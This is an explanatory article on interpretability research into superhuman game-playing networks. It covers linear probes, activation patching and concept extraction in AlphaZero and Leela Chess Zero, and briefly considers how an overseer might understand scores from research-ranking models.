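# Extracting teachable concepts from superhuman game-playing networks

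## What a game-playing network learns and why people want to read it

AlphaZero is a computer program that plays chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go better than any human. The AI company DeepMind introduced it in late 2017. Its developers gave it the rules of each game but no examples of human play, and it learned by playing against itself. What it learned about chess is stored as numbers in a neural network, and several groups of researchers have since tried to work out what those numbers represent.

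People want to read these networks partly to find out how well their decisions can be explained. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) argued that if a strong network's internal representations don't resemble human concepts, there is a limit to how faithfully anyone can explain its decisions. Researchers had already found human-like concepts in other networks, but those networks had trained on human-made data and none outperformed people. AlphaZero trained without human games and plays better than people, and many familiar chess concepts still turned up in it. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, wanted to use the program as a teacher. They searched its network for chess concepts that people do not yet have and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

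### Self-play

For decades, the strongest chess programs scored positions using features that their programmers had specified. Stockfish, the open-source engine that DeepMind chose as AlphaZero's opponent, added up features such as material, pawn structure and king safety, each with its own weight, and searched an enormous number of continuations. Anyone could read its code and see what went into a score.

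AlphaZero has no such list. Training starts from a network with random parameters, as Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe it, so the first games are nonsense. The program chooses the moves for both sides. When a game ends, the rules supply a result $z$: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. Positions from these games become training examples, and the training procedure adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to make this quantity smaller:

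$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^\top \log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here $v$ is the network's prediction of the result and $p$ is its list of probabilities for the possible moves. The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result, and the last term keeps the parameters small. The program improves because of the middle term, where $\pi$ is the list of move probabilities produced by a search. The search uses the network to look ahead, so it picks slightly better moves than the network does alone. Training pulls $p$ towards $\pi$, so the next search starts from a better network and finds better moves again. This cycle continued for 44 million games of chess, which took about nine hours on several thousand of Google's specialised chips.

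The full evaluation followed in December 2018, in Silver, Hubert and colleagues' *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. The trained AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish, winning 155 and losing 6.

### One position, from board to move

AlphaZero plays White in the first game that Silver and colleagues print from that match. Stockfish has just moved its queen to f8 on move 29, and AlphaZero must reply.

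The program first turns the position into an 8×8×119 block of numbers, which can be pictured as 119 sheets of paper, each ruled into the 64 squares of the board. One sheet has a 1 wherever White has a pawn and a 0 everywhere else, and another does the same for White's knights. Six sheets cover one side's pieces, six cover the other's, and two record whether the position has occurred before. The program stacks these 14 sheets for the current position and each of the seven before it, which gives 112. It adds seven more for the other facts the rules require: whose turn it is, the castling rights, the number of moves so far and the number of moves without progress. The sheets don't include the relative values of the pieces, such as a queen being worth more than a knight.

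These numbers then pass through 20 residual blocks. A residual block is a stage of computation that copies the numbers it receives, adds a correction to them and sets any negative result to zero. It calculates the correction by combining the numbers on each square with those on neighbouring squares. The first stage differs slightly because it converts the 119 sheets into the format the others use. After every block there are 256 numbers for each of the 64 squares, or 16,384 in total, which researchers call the activations of that layer. All the later analysis starts from these activations, which have no labels to show what they represent.

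After the twentieth block, the network splits into two heads. The value head outputs a single number, the $v$ of the formula above, which is the predicted result from this position. The policy head outputs a probability for each of 4,672 moves (64 starting squares times 73 ways of leaving a square). The program then sets the probabilities of illegal moves to zero and rescales the rest so they sum to 1.

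AlphaZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search before each move instead of simply playing the move with the highest probability. The search consists of many short simulations that all start from the current position. At each step of a simulation, the program follows the move $a$ with the largest sum $Q + U$. $Q$ is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move. $U$ is a bonus proportional to $P/(1+N)$, where $P$ is the policy head's probability for the move and $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it. The search therefore tries moves with a high $P$ early, but the bonus shrinks with every visit, so after a while it keeps choosing a move only if the results are good. When a simulation reaches a position that the search has not evaluated before, the network evaluates it, and the program includes the new value in the averages of all the moves that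 led there.

During training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for each move. For the position after Black's queen move, Silver and colleagues drew the search tree at intervals from a hundred simulations to a million. The search explored moving a pawn to c6, but AlphaZero played a pawn to d5 instead. In match play, it chooses the move with the most visits.

### Why a score is not a reason

A chess player who asks why the pawn should go to d5 can find a partial answer in the search tree, which anyone can inspect. A strong player can click through the main line and see where it leads. But the tree contains only positions and scores, and each score comes out of the value head after twenty rounds of arithmetic on thousands of unlabelled numbers. The player can learn which move AlphaZero would make here and the result it predicts, but not what to look for in the next game, when the pawns stand differently.

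The famous case comes from Go. Unlike its successor AlphaZero, AlphaGo was trained on thousands of games between human experts before it began to play against itself, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page. In March 2016 it played a five-game match against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opposing stone to press it down, on the fifth line from the edge. David Silver, who led the project, recalls that Go players learn to make this move only on the third or fourth line, in an interview reprinted in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026). Some people watching thought that the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply, according to *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026). He lost the game and then the match, four games to one.

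DeepMind's engineers looked inside the program and found that AlphaGo had put the chance of a human player choosing the move at about one in ten thousand. (Fan Hui, the European champion whom AlphaGo had beaten the year before, explains the figure correctly in a caption at Google Arts & Culture, but people often quote it as the chance of AlphaGo playing the move.) So the engineers knew that the move was strange, and the program's choice implied that it was good, but neither fact explains the move. Marc Lanctot, who had worked on AlphaGo and was watching with colleagues in DeepMind's London office, told Dharna and colleagues that many people in the room could not account for the move and spent the next hour or two guessing at the plan behind it. People were still asking about it after the match. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *What was so great about Move 37*, a reader offered about $50,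 and perhaps as much as $100, for a thorough written explanation.

Silver says that the fifth-line shoulder hit has since become an ordinary part of Go knowledge. If so, human players had to work out the reasons for the move themselves by studying it afterwards.

### Directions in activation space

If the reasons for the network's moves are anywhere, they are presumably in its activations. A single activation may not mean anything a person could name, so researchers look for patterns across many of them.

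The usual way to do this is to treat the 16,384 activations of a layer as coordinates, so that each chess position becomes a point in a space with 16,384 dimensions. A direction in that space is a list of 16,384 weights. A position's score along a direction is the sum of its activations, each multiplied by the matching weight. With only three activations, a position with activations (2, 0, 5) and a direction with weights (1, 0, −0.2) give a score of 2 + 0 − 1 = 1. A position that scores 4 along the same direction has more of whatever the direction measures.

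The working assumption in this research is that concepts are linear, meaning that for a concept such as "White's king is in danger" there is a direction along which dangerous positions score high and safe ones score low. Researchers use the term "concept vector" for a direction they take to represent a concept. Schut and colleagues call the assumption strong, but defend it because it has worked surprisingly often in many kinds of network. They concede that it may cause them to miss things.

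A method that looks only for directions can miss a concept even when a layer holds all the information needed to compute it. Suppose each side has one bishop left, and players want to know whether the two bishops run on squares of opposite colours, which matters a great deal in endgames. Imagine a layer with one activation for White's bishop (1 if it runs on light squares, 0 if on dark) and one for Black's. The bishops are on opposite colours when exactly one of the two activations is 1. No choice of two weights gives both of those cases a higher score than the cases (0, 0) and (1, 1), so the method would miss the concept. A later layer could combine the two activations into a single number, which would give the concept a direction there, but a failed search for a direction is still weak evidence that the network lacks the concept.

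### Two meanings of "concept"

McGrath's group and Schut's group, which share several authors, both write about concepts in AlphaZero but use the word "concept" to mean different things.

McGrath and colleagues define a concept as a function, written by a person in advance, that takes a chess position and returns a number. Their simplest example returns 1 if the side to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. A more complex one scores how freely one side's pieces can move compared with the other's. Many of their concepts come directly from Stockfish's handwritten evaluation. This definition makes checking easy, because anyone can compute the right answer for any position without using AlphaZero and then see whether AlphaZero's activations predict it. The definition is also broad enough to include concepts that players have little use for, such as the number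 of pieces on the a-file.

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge. It is knowledge because it helps somebody solve a task, and a unit because it contains nothing superfluous. In their everyday example, a person who has grasped what a beak is can find beaks on birds she has never seen. They test for a concept by transfer, checking whether another player, human or machine, does better after receiving it, and the number of pieces on the a-file would probably fail this test.

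How a study defines a concept determines what it can discover. If a concept is a function that somebody has already written down, it is already part of human knowledge, so the probing work by McGrath's group can show that AlphaZero shares an idea with people but cannot uncover an idea that people lack. A concept defined as a unit of knowledge needs no prior formula or name, but researchers then have no known answer to check it against. When Schut's group extract a concept from the network, they have a vector and some positions that exemplify it, and they admit that the concept is hard to label without oversimplifying it.

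### What the machine has and people lack

Schut and colleagues draw machine and human knowledge as two overlapping circles. M is what the machine represents, together with the abilities that come with it, and H is what humans know. The overlap holds ideas common to both, such as the value of a safe king, and part of H lies outside M. They are most interested in M−H ("M minus H"), which is what the machine represents and humans do not yet know. Move 37 is their standard example. It also shows that what belongs in M−H can change, since according to Silver the idea behind the move is now part of H.

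AlphaZero's strength does not prove that M−H contains anything for chess. A program can beat people by raw calculation, using ideas that every club player has, and Schut's group list this as one possible source of superhuman play before setting it aside. The match against Stockfish gives some reason to look further. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million, yet AlphaZero still won with a tenth of its opponent's thinking time. Its judgement of each position must therefore have been much better than Stockfish's, though each judgement also took far more computation, which makes the comparison less lopsided. But this shows only that the network contains more than the handwritten list did, and the difference could be knowledge that grandmasters already have, since they also know a great deal that nobody has managed to write into an engine. To find out whether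 M−H contains anything people can use, someone has to extract a candidate from the network and try to teach it.

### Scores for research ideas

Chess is a safe place to try extracting concepts, because little depends on whether people understand a program's moves. Understanding matters more for programs whose scores could decide what people work on. One example is a research-value model, which is trained on outcomes, such as citations or experimental results, to score or rank research ideas. *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) presents a simple one that takes a research goal and a description of an idea and returns one of five levels of expected citation impact, without an explanation.

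*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a model called Scientific Judge that appears easier to interpret. The model compares two papers by their titles and abstracts, writes out its reasoning and then picks the one it predicts will have more citations. But the training reward depends only on whether the pick is right, so the written reasoning may or may not describe what drove the choice.

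Suppose an overseer must approve, reject or correct what such a model recommends, and the model ranks an odd-looking project above everything else on the list. Her position is roughly that of Lanctot and his colleagues in London, except that their game had a result within hours. Could the procedure that Schut's group used on AlphaZero give her the reason behind the score, in a form she can learn and judge, before she decides whether to act on the recommendation?

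## Finding human chess concepts with linear probes

Schut's group had some reason to expect understandable ideas in AlphaZero's network, because McGrath and colleagues had already found familiar chess concepts there. The earlier study appeared in final form in 2022, and Vladimir Kramnik, world chess champion from 2000 to 2007, was a coauthor. McGrath's group wrote each concept as a function of the position, then tested how well a very simple model could predict the function's output from the network's activations.

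The functions they took from Stockfish 8 include its scores for material, mobility, king safety and threats, as well as its total score. The group added 116 functions of their own, including whether the side to move is in check, whether it can capture the opponent's queen, and whether it has a pawn pinned to its king.

The positions came from 100,000 games randomly chosen from ChessBase, an archive of human chess. After removing duplicates, the researchers drew 100,000 positions to train the probes, 30,000 to choose their settings and 30,000 to test them. For yes/no concepts, they used equal numbers of positions with and without the concept, which left fewer training positions for rare concepts (as few as 50,363). AlphaZero's parameters stayed fixed.

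### How a probe works

The simple model is a linear probe, which computes a position's score along a direction in a layer's activation space and then adds a constant. Write $x$ for a position, $h_d(x)$ for the activations after block $d$, $w$ for the direction's weights and $b$ for the constant. For a concept that can take many values, such as mobility, the probe's prediction is

$$g(x) = w \cdot h_d(x) + b$$

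For a yes/no concept, the probe also passes this sum through the logistic function $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training looks for the weights that make the following quantity as small as possible, where $c(x)$ is the correct value of the concept:

$$\text{average of } \big(g(x) - c(x)\big)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|$$

The first term penalises wrong predictions. The second, an L1 penalty, applies to every nonzero weight, so the probe relies on comparatively few activations. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the strength of the L1 penalty. The trained weights are a candidate concept vector for a concept that people already have.

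McGrath and colleagues trained a new probe for every combination of concept, layer and checkpoint (a copy of the network saved at some point in training). They scored the yes/no probes by the share of test positions they got right, rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and perfection scores 1. A probe that is right 90% of the time therefore scores 0.8. For the other concepts they used the coefficient of determination:

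$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (c(x) - g(x))^2}{\sum (c(x) - \bar{c})^2}$$

Here $\bar{c}$ is the concept's average value. An $r^2$ of 0 means the probe does no better than always guessing that average, and an $r^2$ of 0.75 means its squared error is a quarter of what that guess would give.

The bishop-pair function, for example, returns 1 when the side to move has bishops on both colours of square. When White is to move, a probe applied directly to the input can usually detect this from the sheet that marks White's bishops. The probe gives every square on that sheet a weight of 2 and everything else a weight of 0, and its constant is −3. Two bishops then produce 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, which the logistic function turns into 0.73. One bishop produces −1, which becomes 0.27. If an output above 0.5 counts as a yes, the probe is wrong only in rare positions, such as when White has promoted a pawn to a second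 bishop on the same colour of square as the first.

### What the controls rule out

The probe plays no part in the network's computation, so a high score for the bishop pair in block 10 might only mean that the information was already in the input and was preserved up to that block. The researchers therefore also trained probes on the raw input and credited each layer only with its improvement over the raw-input score.

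The network might also make a concept easier to read by accident. Each block turns the board into thousands of numbers, and even random arithmetic can produce a combination that a probe can exploit. To check for this, McGrath and colleagues ran the same probes on the network before training, when its parameters were still random. If a concept scores well after training but badly before it, the difference must come from training.

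The remaining worry is that the probe, with more than 16,000 adjustable weights, might find a pattern in anything. To test this, the group gave it random labels to predict. It scored zero at every layer and checkpoint, as it should when tested on positions it has not seen.

None of these controls shows whether AlphaZero uses a concept when it chooses a move. The scores are correlations, as McGrath and colleagues say. Testing for use takes other methods, such as the behavioural tests that Lovering, Forde and colleagues ran on a program for the board game Hex in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022).

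### What, when and where

The group plotted each concept's scores against training time and network depth in what they called what-when-where plots. In many of these plots, the score is low at the input and in the untrained network, and often stays low until around step 32,000 of the million training steps. After that, it rises quickly through the early blocks and levels off, typically after block 10. McGrath and colleagues infer that the network has finished computing these concepts by that block, and that the later blocks either select moves or compute things that the group's concept functions don't cover.

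Stockfish's total score follows this pattern, and the probes recovered it fairly well, with an $r^2$ above 0.75 according to the longer version of the paper by McGrath and colleagues. The best result came at block 10 at the end of training. For whether the opponent threatens checkmate in one move, the probe's score instead keeps rising throughout the network, which makes sense if the later blocks work out the consequences of possible moves.

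Other concepts became harder to predict later in training or deeper in the network. Stockfish's threats score became easier to predict as AlphaZero improved, then harder as it improved further. Material became harder to predict from the later layers after about 100,000 steps. Imbalance, a Stockfish term that rewards particular combinations of pieces such as the bishop pair, could be predicted from the early layers but not from the last one. The probes also did poorly on some pawn concepts. As with the opposite-coloured bishops, a low score doesn't show that the network lacks the concept. The network might also have something better than Stockfish's formula.

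The group examined the positions where the total-score probe's predictions were furthest from Stockfish's score. In 12 of them the probe rated White's chances higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 Black was about to lose its queen in an exchange. Stockfish's formula can count that queen at full value because its search plays out exchanges before relying on the score. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network seems to have learned to anticipate the capture. This explanation is a hypothesis about a dozen positions, but it shows how a probe's prediction can differ from Stockfish's score because the network has information that the human formula leaves out.

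Nobody outside DeepMind could check these results directly, because the company did not release AlphaZero's parameters. Hammersborg and Strümke (2023), in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, repeated the procedure on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that volunteers trained in the same style and whose models have almost the same architecture. They tested eight chess concepts and a set of random labels on 12 checkpoints and found a striking similarity to the AlphaZero plots. The eight concepts were mostly basic ones, such as being in check or having doubled pawns, so the replication doesn't test the subtler Stockfish terms. But the similarity makes it unlikely that the main pattern was specific to one training run.

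### What the value head responds to

A concept can be readable in the middle of the network and still have little to do with the evaluation that comes out at the end. McGrath and colleagues therefore turned the procedure round. They left the activations aside and tried to predict the value head's output from the human concepts:

$$\hat{v}(x) = \tanh\big(w_1 c_1(x) + w_2 c_2(x) + \dots + b\big)$$

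The tanh function keeps the prediction between −1 and 1, the same range as the value head's output. The size of each weight suggests how much the evaluation changes with that concept when the others stay the same.

The first linear model used only the differences between the two sides' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. After about 128,000 training steps, its weights had moved close to the values beginners learn, with a knight or bishop worth three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine.

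Next they used six of Stockfish's broader scores, rescaled so that the weights were comparable. At the start of training, none of the weights differed reliably from zero. The weights for material and space first did at 2,000 steps. Those for king safety, threats and mobility followed only after 8,000 steps and grew substantially from 32,000 steps onwards, around when the probes began to find these concepts in the activations. Imbalance had a small weight at 32,000 steps that soon disappeared, which fits its absence from the last layer.

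Kramnik's analysis gives some support for this order. Before seeing the other results, he studied games between versions of AlphaZero from different points in training. The version from step 32,000 won all 100 of its games against the one from step 16,000, which he attributed to a much better grasp of material. The version from step 64,000 beat the one from step 32,000 by 79 wins to 1, with 20 draws, and he thought it had improved mainly in king safety.

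McGrath and colleagues report the weights in their article but not how well the whole formula fits, so we can't tell how much of the value the human concepts leave unexplained. The nearest available figure is for a different engine, Stockfish 14.1, which could evaluate positions with either its old handwritten formula or a small neural network that had made it considerably stronger. In *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, Pálsson and Björnsson (2023) ran both on 100,000 positions and tried to predict the network's evaluation from the 13 terms of the handwritten formula. They report that the terms explained less than half of the variation.

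Another result in the same paper conflicts with that figure. Pálsson and Björnsson also divided the $r^2$ among the 13 terms using Shapley values, which average what each term adds over the different combinations of other terms. These shares should add up to the total $r^2$. They do for the handwritten evaluation, where they add up to 1, but for the network they add up to about 0.75, which would leave only a quarter unexplained. They don't reconcile the two numbers. By either number, a weighted sum of the human terms misses a substantial part of the network's judgement.

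As with AlphaZero's win over Stockfish, the missing part could be knowledge that people already have. Some of it could come from familiar concepts combined in a way that a weighted sum can't express (an isolated pawn, for instance, matters more in an endgame). Some could come from human ideas that the handwritten formula captures badly, and king safety looks like an example. Its share of the explained variation was 0.086 for the handwritten evaluation and only 0.019 for the network. But when Pálsson and Björnsson looked at positions where the two evaluations disagreed about who was clearly better, the network often evaluated attacks on the king more realistically. The handwritten formula tended to overestimate the danger from any queen or rook that could attack the king immediately. So the network did take king safety into account, and probably measured it better than the formula used to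 detect it.

They also found that Stockfish's network could detect forks and upcoming pawn promotions without any search. This is relevant to the doomed queens in AlphaZero's case. Stockfish's network has no policy head, so a network can apparently gain a little tactical foresight just by learning to evaluate positions.

### Looking for patterns without labels

The plots suggested that AlphaZero's later blocks were computing things the written concepts didn't cover. To start looking for these, McGrath and colleagues tried non-negative matrix factorisation, which needs no labels.

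The method relies on the activations never being negative. It approximates the 256 numbers at each square as a sum of different amounts of a small set of patterns, called factors, which are shared across many squares and positions. Because the method can add factors but never subtract them, each factor tends to represent a separate part of the whole. The researchers can then colour the board by how strongly a factor is present on each square and look at many such boards to guess what the factor represents.

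They used 36 factors for each of the 20 blocks, or 720 in all, and put the results online. Several made sense to human readers, but most of the factors in the later layers remained unexplained. This could be because the later blocks contain ideas without human names, because the factorisation split the activations in the wrong places, or because the factors dealt with the mechanics of picking a move. The method can't distinguish between these explanations. At the end of the paper, the group asked whether anyone could go beyond finding human knowledge and learn something new. Schut's group later took up that question, starting from AlphaZero's search.

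*Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) applies a newer label-free method to Leela Chess Zero. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to represent activations using a few features from a long list. In this version, researchers compare the features of a good line of play with those of a worse line from the same game tree for hints about what a feature might be for. Somebody still has to look at the features and decide what they mean.

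### Different routes through the openings

If strong play required learning one particular set of ideas in one order, AlphaZero's development might repeat the history of human chess. McGrath and colleagues tested this by comparing AlphaZero's opening moves with those from centuries of human games.

The variety of first moves can be measured as entropy, in bits. An even choice among all 20 possible first moves has an entropy of 4.32 bits, and always playing the same move has an entropy of 0. AlphaZero's policy head started at 4.32 bits and fell to an average of 2.86 after a million training steps, which is about as varied as an even choice among seven moves. Human openings became more varied over time. Recorded games from 1400 to 1800 have an entropy of only 0.33 bits, because nearly everyone advanced the king's pawn two squares, but top-level play had reached 1.87 bits by the end of the twentieth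 century. The comparison is a little unfair, since the human record reflects many fairly expert players, while AlphaZero's includes early training, when it played weakly.

A more troubling result came from training AlphaZero several times with different random starting parameters. In the Ruy Lopez, a classical opening, many players now think Black can equally well reply on move three with a pawn to a6 or with the Berlin defence, which brings out the king's knight. Two of four training runs gave the pawn move probabilities of 89% and 86%, and the other two gave the Berlin 93% and 89%. So chance determined which of two roughly equally good moves each network strongly preferred.

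This complicates learning from such a network, because a preference that looks like insight may not appear in another training run of the same program. Anyone who wants to teach people an idea from AlphaZero would want to know whether it leads to better moves or merely reflects how one network developed.

### How far to trust a probe's score

By 2024, linear probes had become a standard tool for studying game-playing networks. In *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* (2024), Pálsson and Björnsson tested whether a high probe score is a reliable sign that a concept matters to the network. They compared a linear probe with two more flexible ones, a small neural network and a set of decision trees.

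The researchers started with a case in which they knew the right answer. They trained a network to compress a chess position from 768 numbers to 32 and then rebuild it, which it learned to do almost perfectly. The 32 numbers must therefore contain whether White has a queen, or the rebuilt board couldn't show it. Yet the linear probe's accuracy on those numbers peaked and then fell as training went on. The neural-network probe tracked the information much better. The problem should be milder in AlphaZero, whose layers have far more than 32 numbers, but this result is another reason not to conclude much from a low probe score.

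In their main experiment, Pálsson and Björnsson retrained Stockfish's network six times, each time leaving out every position in which a certain concept held, such as only one side having a bishop pair. Each retrained network played 9,000 games against a version trained on all the positions. They used the drop in Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength, to estimate how much the concept mattered.

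| Concept missing from training | Drop in Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Only one side has a queen | 31.6 |
| Only one side has a bishop pair | 21.7 |
| Only one side has a rook pair | 11.7 |
| Only one side has a knight pair | 10.0 |
| Each side has one bishop, on opposite colours | 6.7 |
| Exactly five pawns on dark squares | 1.8 |

The last concept was a dummy expected to be useless, and its drop is within the margin of error. The linear probe's accuracy on the normal network had a correlation of 0.69 with these drops, so it carried some information about importance. But the accuracies for the bishop pair and the knight pair were almost identical, although the drop for the bishop pair was about twice as large.

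More surprisingly, for the less important concepts, the probes did about as well on a network whose training never included the concept as on the normal one. A probe can evidently reconstruct a concept from other information that the network uses.

Pálsson and Björnsson got a much better guide to importance by measuring how far a probe's accuracy fell when they removed the concept from training. For the neural-network probe, this fall had a correlation of 0.92 with the Elo drop. Comparing the normal network with an untrained one, as in one of the AlphaZero controls, gave no such improvement. That control is good evidence that training changed what the network represents, but it can't rank concepts by importance. All these correlations are based on only six concepts, and Pálsson and Björnsson acknowledge that leaving out positions may remove other useful knowledge along with the intended concept.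 Their method also requires the resources to train the network again.

More recent work on a different kind of network reached more pessimistic conclusions. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) probed a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. This one plays at grandmaster level without any search. In its early layers, the best probes recognised concepts such as knight outposts and control of the centre with about 80 to 85% accuracy. By layer 15 of 18, accuracy had fallen to 50 to 65%. The paper describes the later layers as alien and concludes that the representations that win games drift away from human thinking.

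Lomasov and colleagues also built a set of 240 positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back rank so that memorised openings are no help. Probes trained on ordinary chess did worse on these positions. They put the loss at 10 to 20% and take it as a sign that the network memorises patterns instead of understanding principles. For their best method, however, their results show a loss of 4 to 11 percentage points.

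The drop in the later layers resembles what happened to material and imbalance in AlphaZero, but "alien" seems too strong. A layer close to the output may have discarded information that is no longer useful for choosing a move. The probes also learned from far less data than those in the AlphaZero study, using a standard test collection of 1,500 labelled positions rather than 100,000 for each concept. That may be why the neural-network probe, which should be the most capable, did worst. The transformer plays Chess960 at closer to amateur level, so its activations there may be a poor guide to how it represents ordinary chess.

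*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) uses the same Stockfish 8 concepts without relying on probe accuracy. It takes the move probabilities that each layer of a chess network would produce and calculates the expected change in each concept's value under those probabilities. This can show, for example, that a layer's moves tend to improve mobility, whether or not a probe can read mobility from the layer's activations.

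## Testing whether the network uses a concept it represents

A successful linear probe shows only that a layer contains information in a form that a simple model can read. To find out whether the network's later layers use that information, researchers have to change the activations, run the rest of the computation, and see whether the move or the value changes.

A toy network shows the difference. Suppose a layer has three activations: $h_1$ measures a player's extra material, $h_2$ the danger to the player's king and $h_3$ the number of pieces on the a-file. The next layer computes the value as

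$$v = h_1 - 0.5\,h_2 + 0 \cdot h_3$$

A probe with a weight of 1 on $h_3$ predicts the number of pieces on the a-file perfectly. But changing $h_3$ from 4 to 0 doesn't change $v$, while changing $h_2$ from 2 to 0 raises $v$ by 1. The network represents both concepts but uses only the danger to the king. In a real network, the activations pass through many more layers, so researchers can't see this from the formula and have to test it by changing the activations.

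### Behavioural tests in Hex

A less demanding test checks whether the program's play is consistent with using the concept, without changing its activations. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* combines this test with probing in Hex, a game in which two players take turns filling hexagonal cells, each trying to connect two opposite edges of the board. The researchers studied an AlphaZero-style agent on a 9×9 board at 21 points in its training, using nine patterns familiar to Hex players. The simplest is the bridge, two pieces that don't touch but share two empty neighbouring cells. If the opponent fills one of these cells, the player can connect the pieces by filling the other.

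For each pattern, the researchers trained probes on 2,500 boards. As a control, they trained other probes on boards with the cells scrambled in the same way each time, which preserved the information but removed any meaningful Hex patterns. For the behavioural test, they built 100 boards per pattern. On a bridge board, the opponent plays in one of the two shared cells, and the agent loses the game unless it replies in the other.

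By the end of training, the agent could use every pattern that helps to connect pieces, and the probes could detect these patterns, but the agent's behaviour started to improve before the probe results did. The researchers suggest that the tree search first finds a pattern by trying out moves, and training then builds it into the network. So an agent can pass a behavioural test before its network represents the concept in a form that a probe can detect.

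A failed test can also be ambiguous. A dead cell is one that cannot affect the result, whoever fills it. In about a quarter of the tests with such cells, the fully trained agent still wasted a move on one. The probes were also worse at detecting these patterns, so the agent may not have learned them well. But training rewards only winning, so it doesn't discourage wasted moves when the agent is winning anyway.

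The researchers acknowledge that they didn't test for a causal link between the two kinds of result. They would have needed an intervention to show, for example, that the agent makes a mistake on a particular board because its network fails to represent the bridge there.

### An activation-patching experiment from start to finish

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, 2024) intervened on Leela Chess Zero to test whether its network considers future moves. The version they used is a 15-layer transformer that keeps a separate list of 768 activations for each of the 64 squares. They used only the policy head's move probabilities, without tree search, so any looking ahead had to happen inside the network.

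In one position the researchers studied, White can win by moving a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to capture the knight with a pawn, and White's rook then moves from d4 to h4, giving checkmate. The researchers count each player's turn separately, so the rook move is the third move. They wanted to know whether the network chooses the knight move partly because of the rook move that follows.

They first needed a nearly identical position in which the knight move is no longer good. Their program generated a few hundred candidates by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving one other piece. It kept only changes that reduced Leela's probability for the knight move to below 10% but hardly affected a much weaker network's preference for it. The weaker network stands in for simple rules of thumb, so a change that barely affects its preference probably matters only to a player who looks further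 ahead. In this example, the altered square was h6.

To do activation patching, the researchers first ran Leela on the altered position and saved all its activations. Then they ran it on the original position, but at one layer they replaced the 768 activations of a single square with the saved ones and ran the remaining layers as usual. If the probability $p$ of the knight move falls, the later layers depended on something in that square's original activations. The researchers measured the fall in log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and repeated the procedure for each square and layer, for a total of 960 replacements per position.

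In the early layers, patching h6 had the largest effect, because the two positions differ there. In the last layers, patching g6 did, because the policy head calculates a move's probability from the activations on the squares where the move starts and ends. But in the middle layers, the most important square was h4, which the rook would reach only on the third move.

### What Leela looks ahead to

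Jenner and colleagues found the same pattern across 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves and the weaker network does not. Patching the third move's target square at layer 10 reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the targets of the first and third moves, the largest effect from any square in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.

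The information also has to get from the third move's target square to the first move's. In a transformer, attention heads pass information between squares, and each head has a 64 × 64 table of weights that determine how much passes between each pair. One head in layer 12 often had a large weight for passing information from the third move's target square to the first move's. Setting this weight to zero reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

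Other heads connect squares that are a knight's, bishop's or rook's move apart. In the example, the researchers could block information from leaving h4 through the rook heads. The network could still represent the rook's arrival on h4 but could no longer use these heads to work out what the rook would attack. Blocking the heads for the relevant piece in this way reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles tested, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

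Finally, the group trained a probe to predict the third move's target square. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% on a network with random parameters. This is further evidence that Leela represents a future move, and together with the interventions, it makes a good case that Leela uses that move to choose the present one.

The evidence is strongest for sacrifices. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a piece. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles, where the special weight in layer 12 mattered less than the head's remaining weights. Jenner and colleagues also deliberately chose hard puzzles, so their results don't show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary positions, and they followed only one line of play in each puzzle.

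Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied alternative lines in 609 puzzles where Leela favored two good first moves about equally. Disrupting the activations on the square where one line's third move would land often made Leela more likely to choose the other line. This suggests that Leela's choice depends on where each line leads. Cruz also found effects from the fifth move and, more weakly, the seventh.

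The opponent's moves are the clearest example of information the network represents but may not use. Probes could predict where the opponent would move on the second and fourth moves, but patching those squares had no significant direct effect when they differed from the player's own target squares. The network might use the information in a way that patching one square at a time can't detect, or it might hardly use it. Cruz concedes that the experiments can't show whether Leela is planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching.

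### When the solution doesn't become the move

Even if a network computes a good plan and its later layers use it, the network may still give another move a higher probability. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* reports many such cases in the same Leela network. The paper obtains each layer's move probabilities by sending that layer's activations to the policy head and cancelling the contributions of all later layers.

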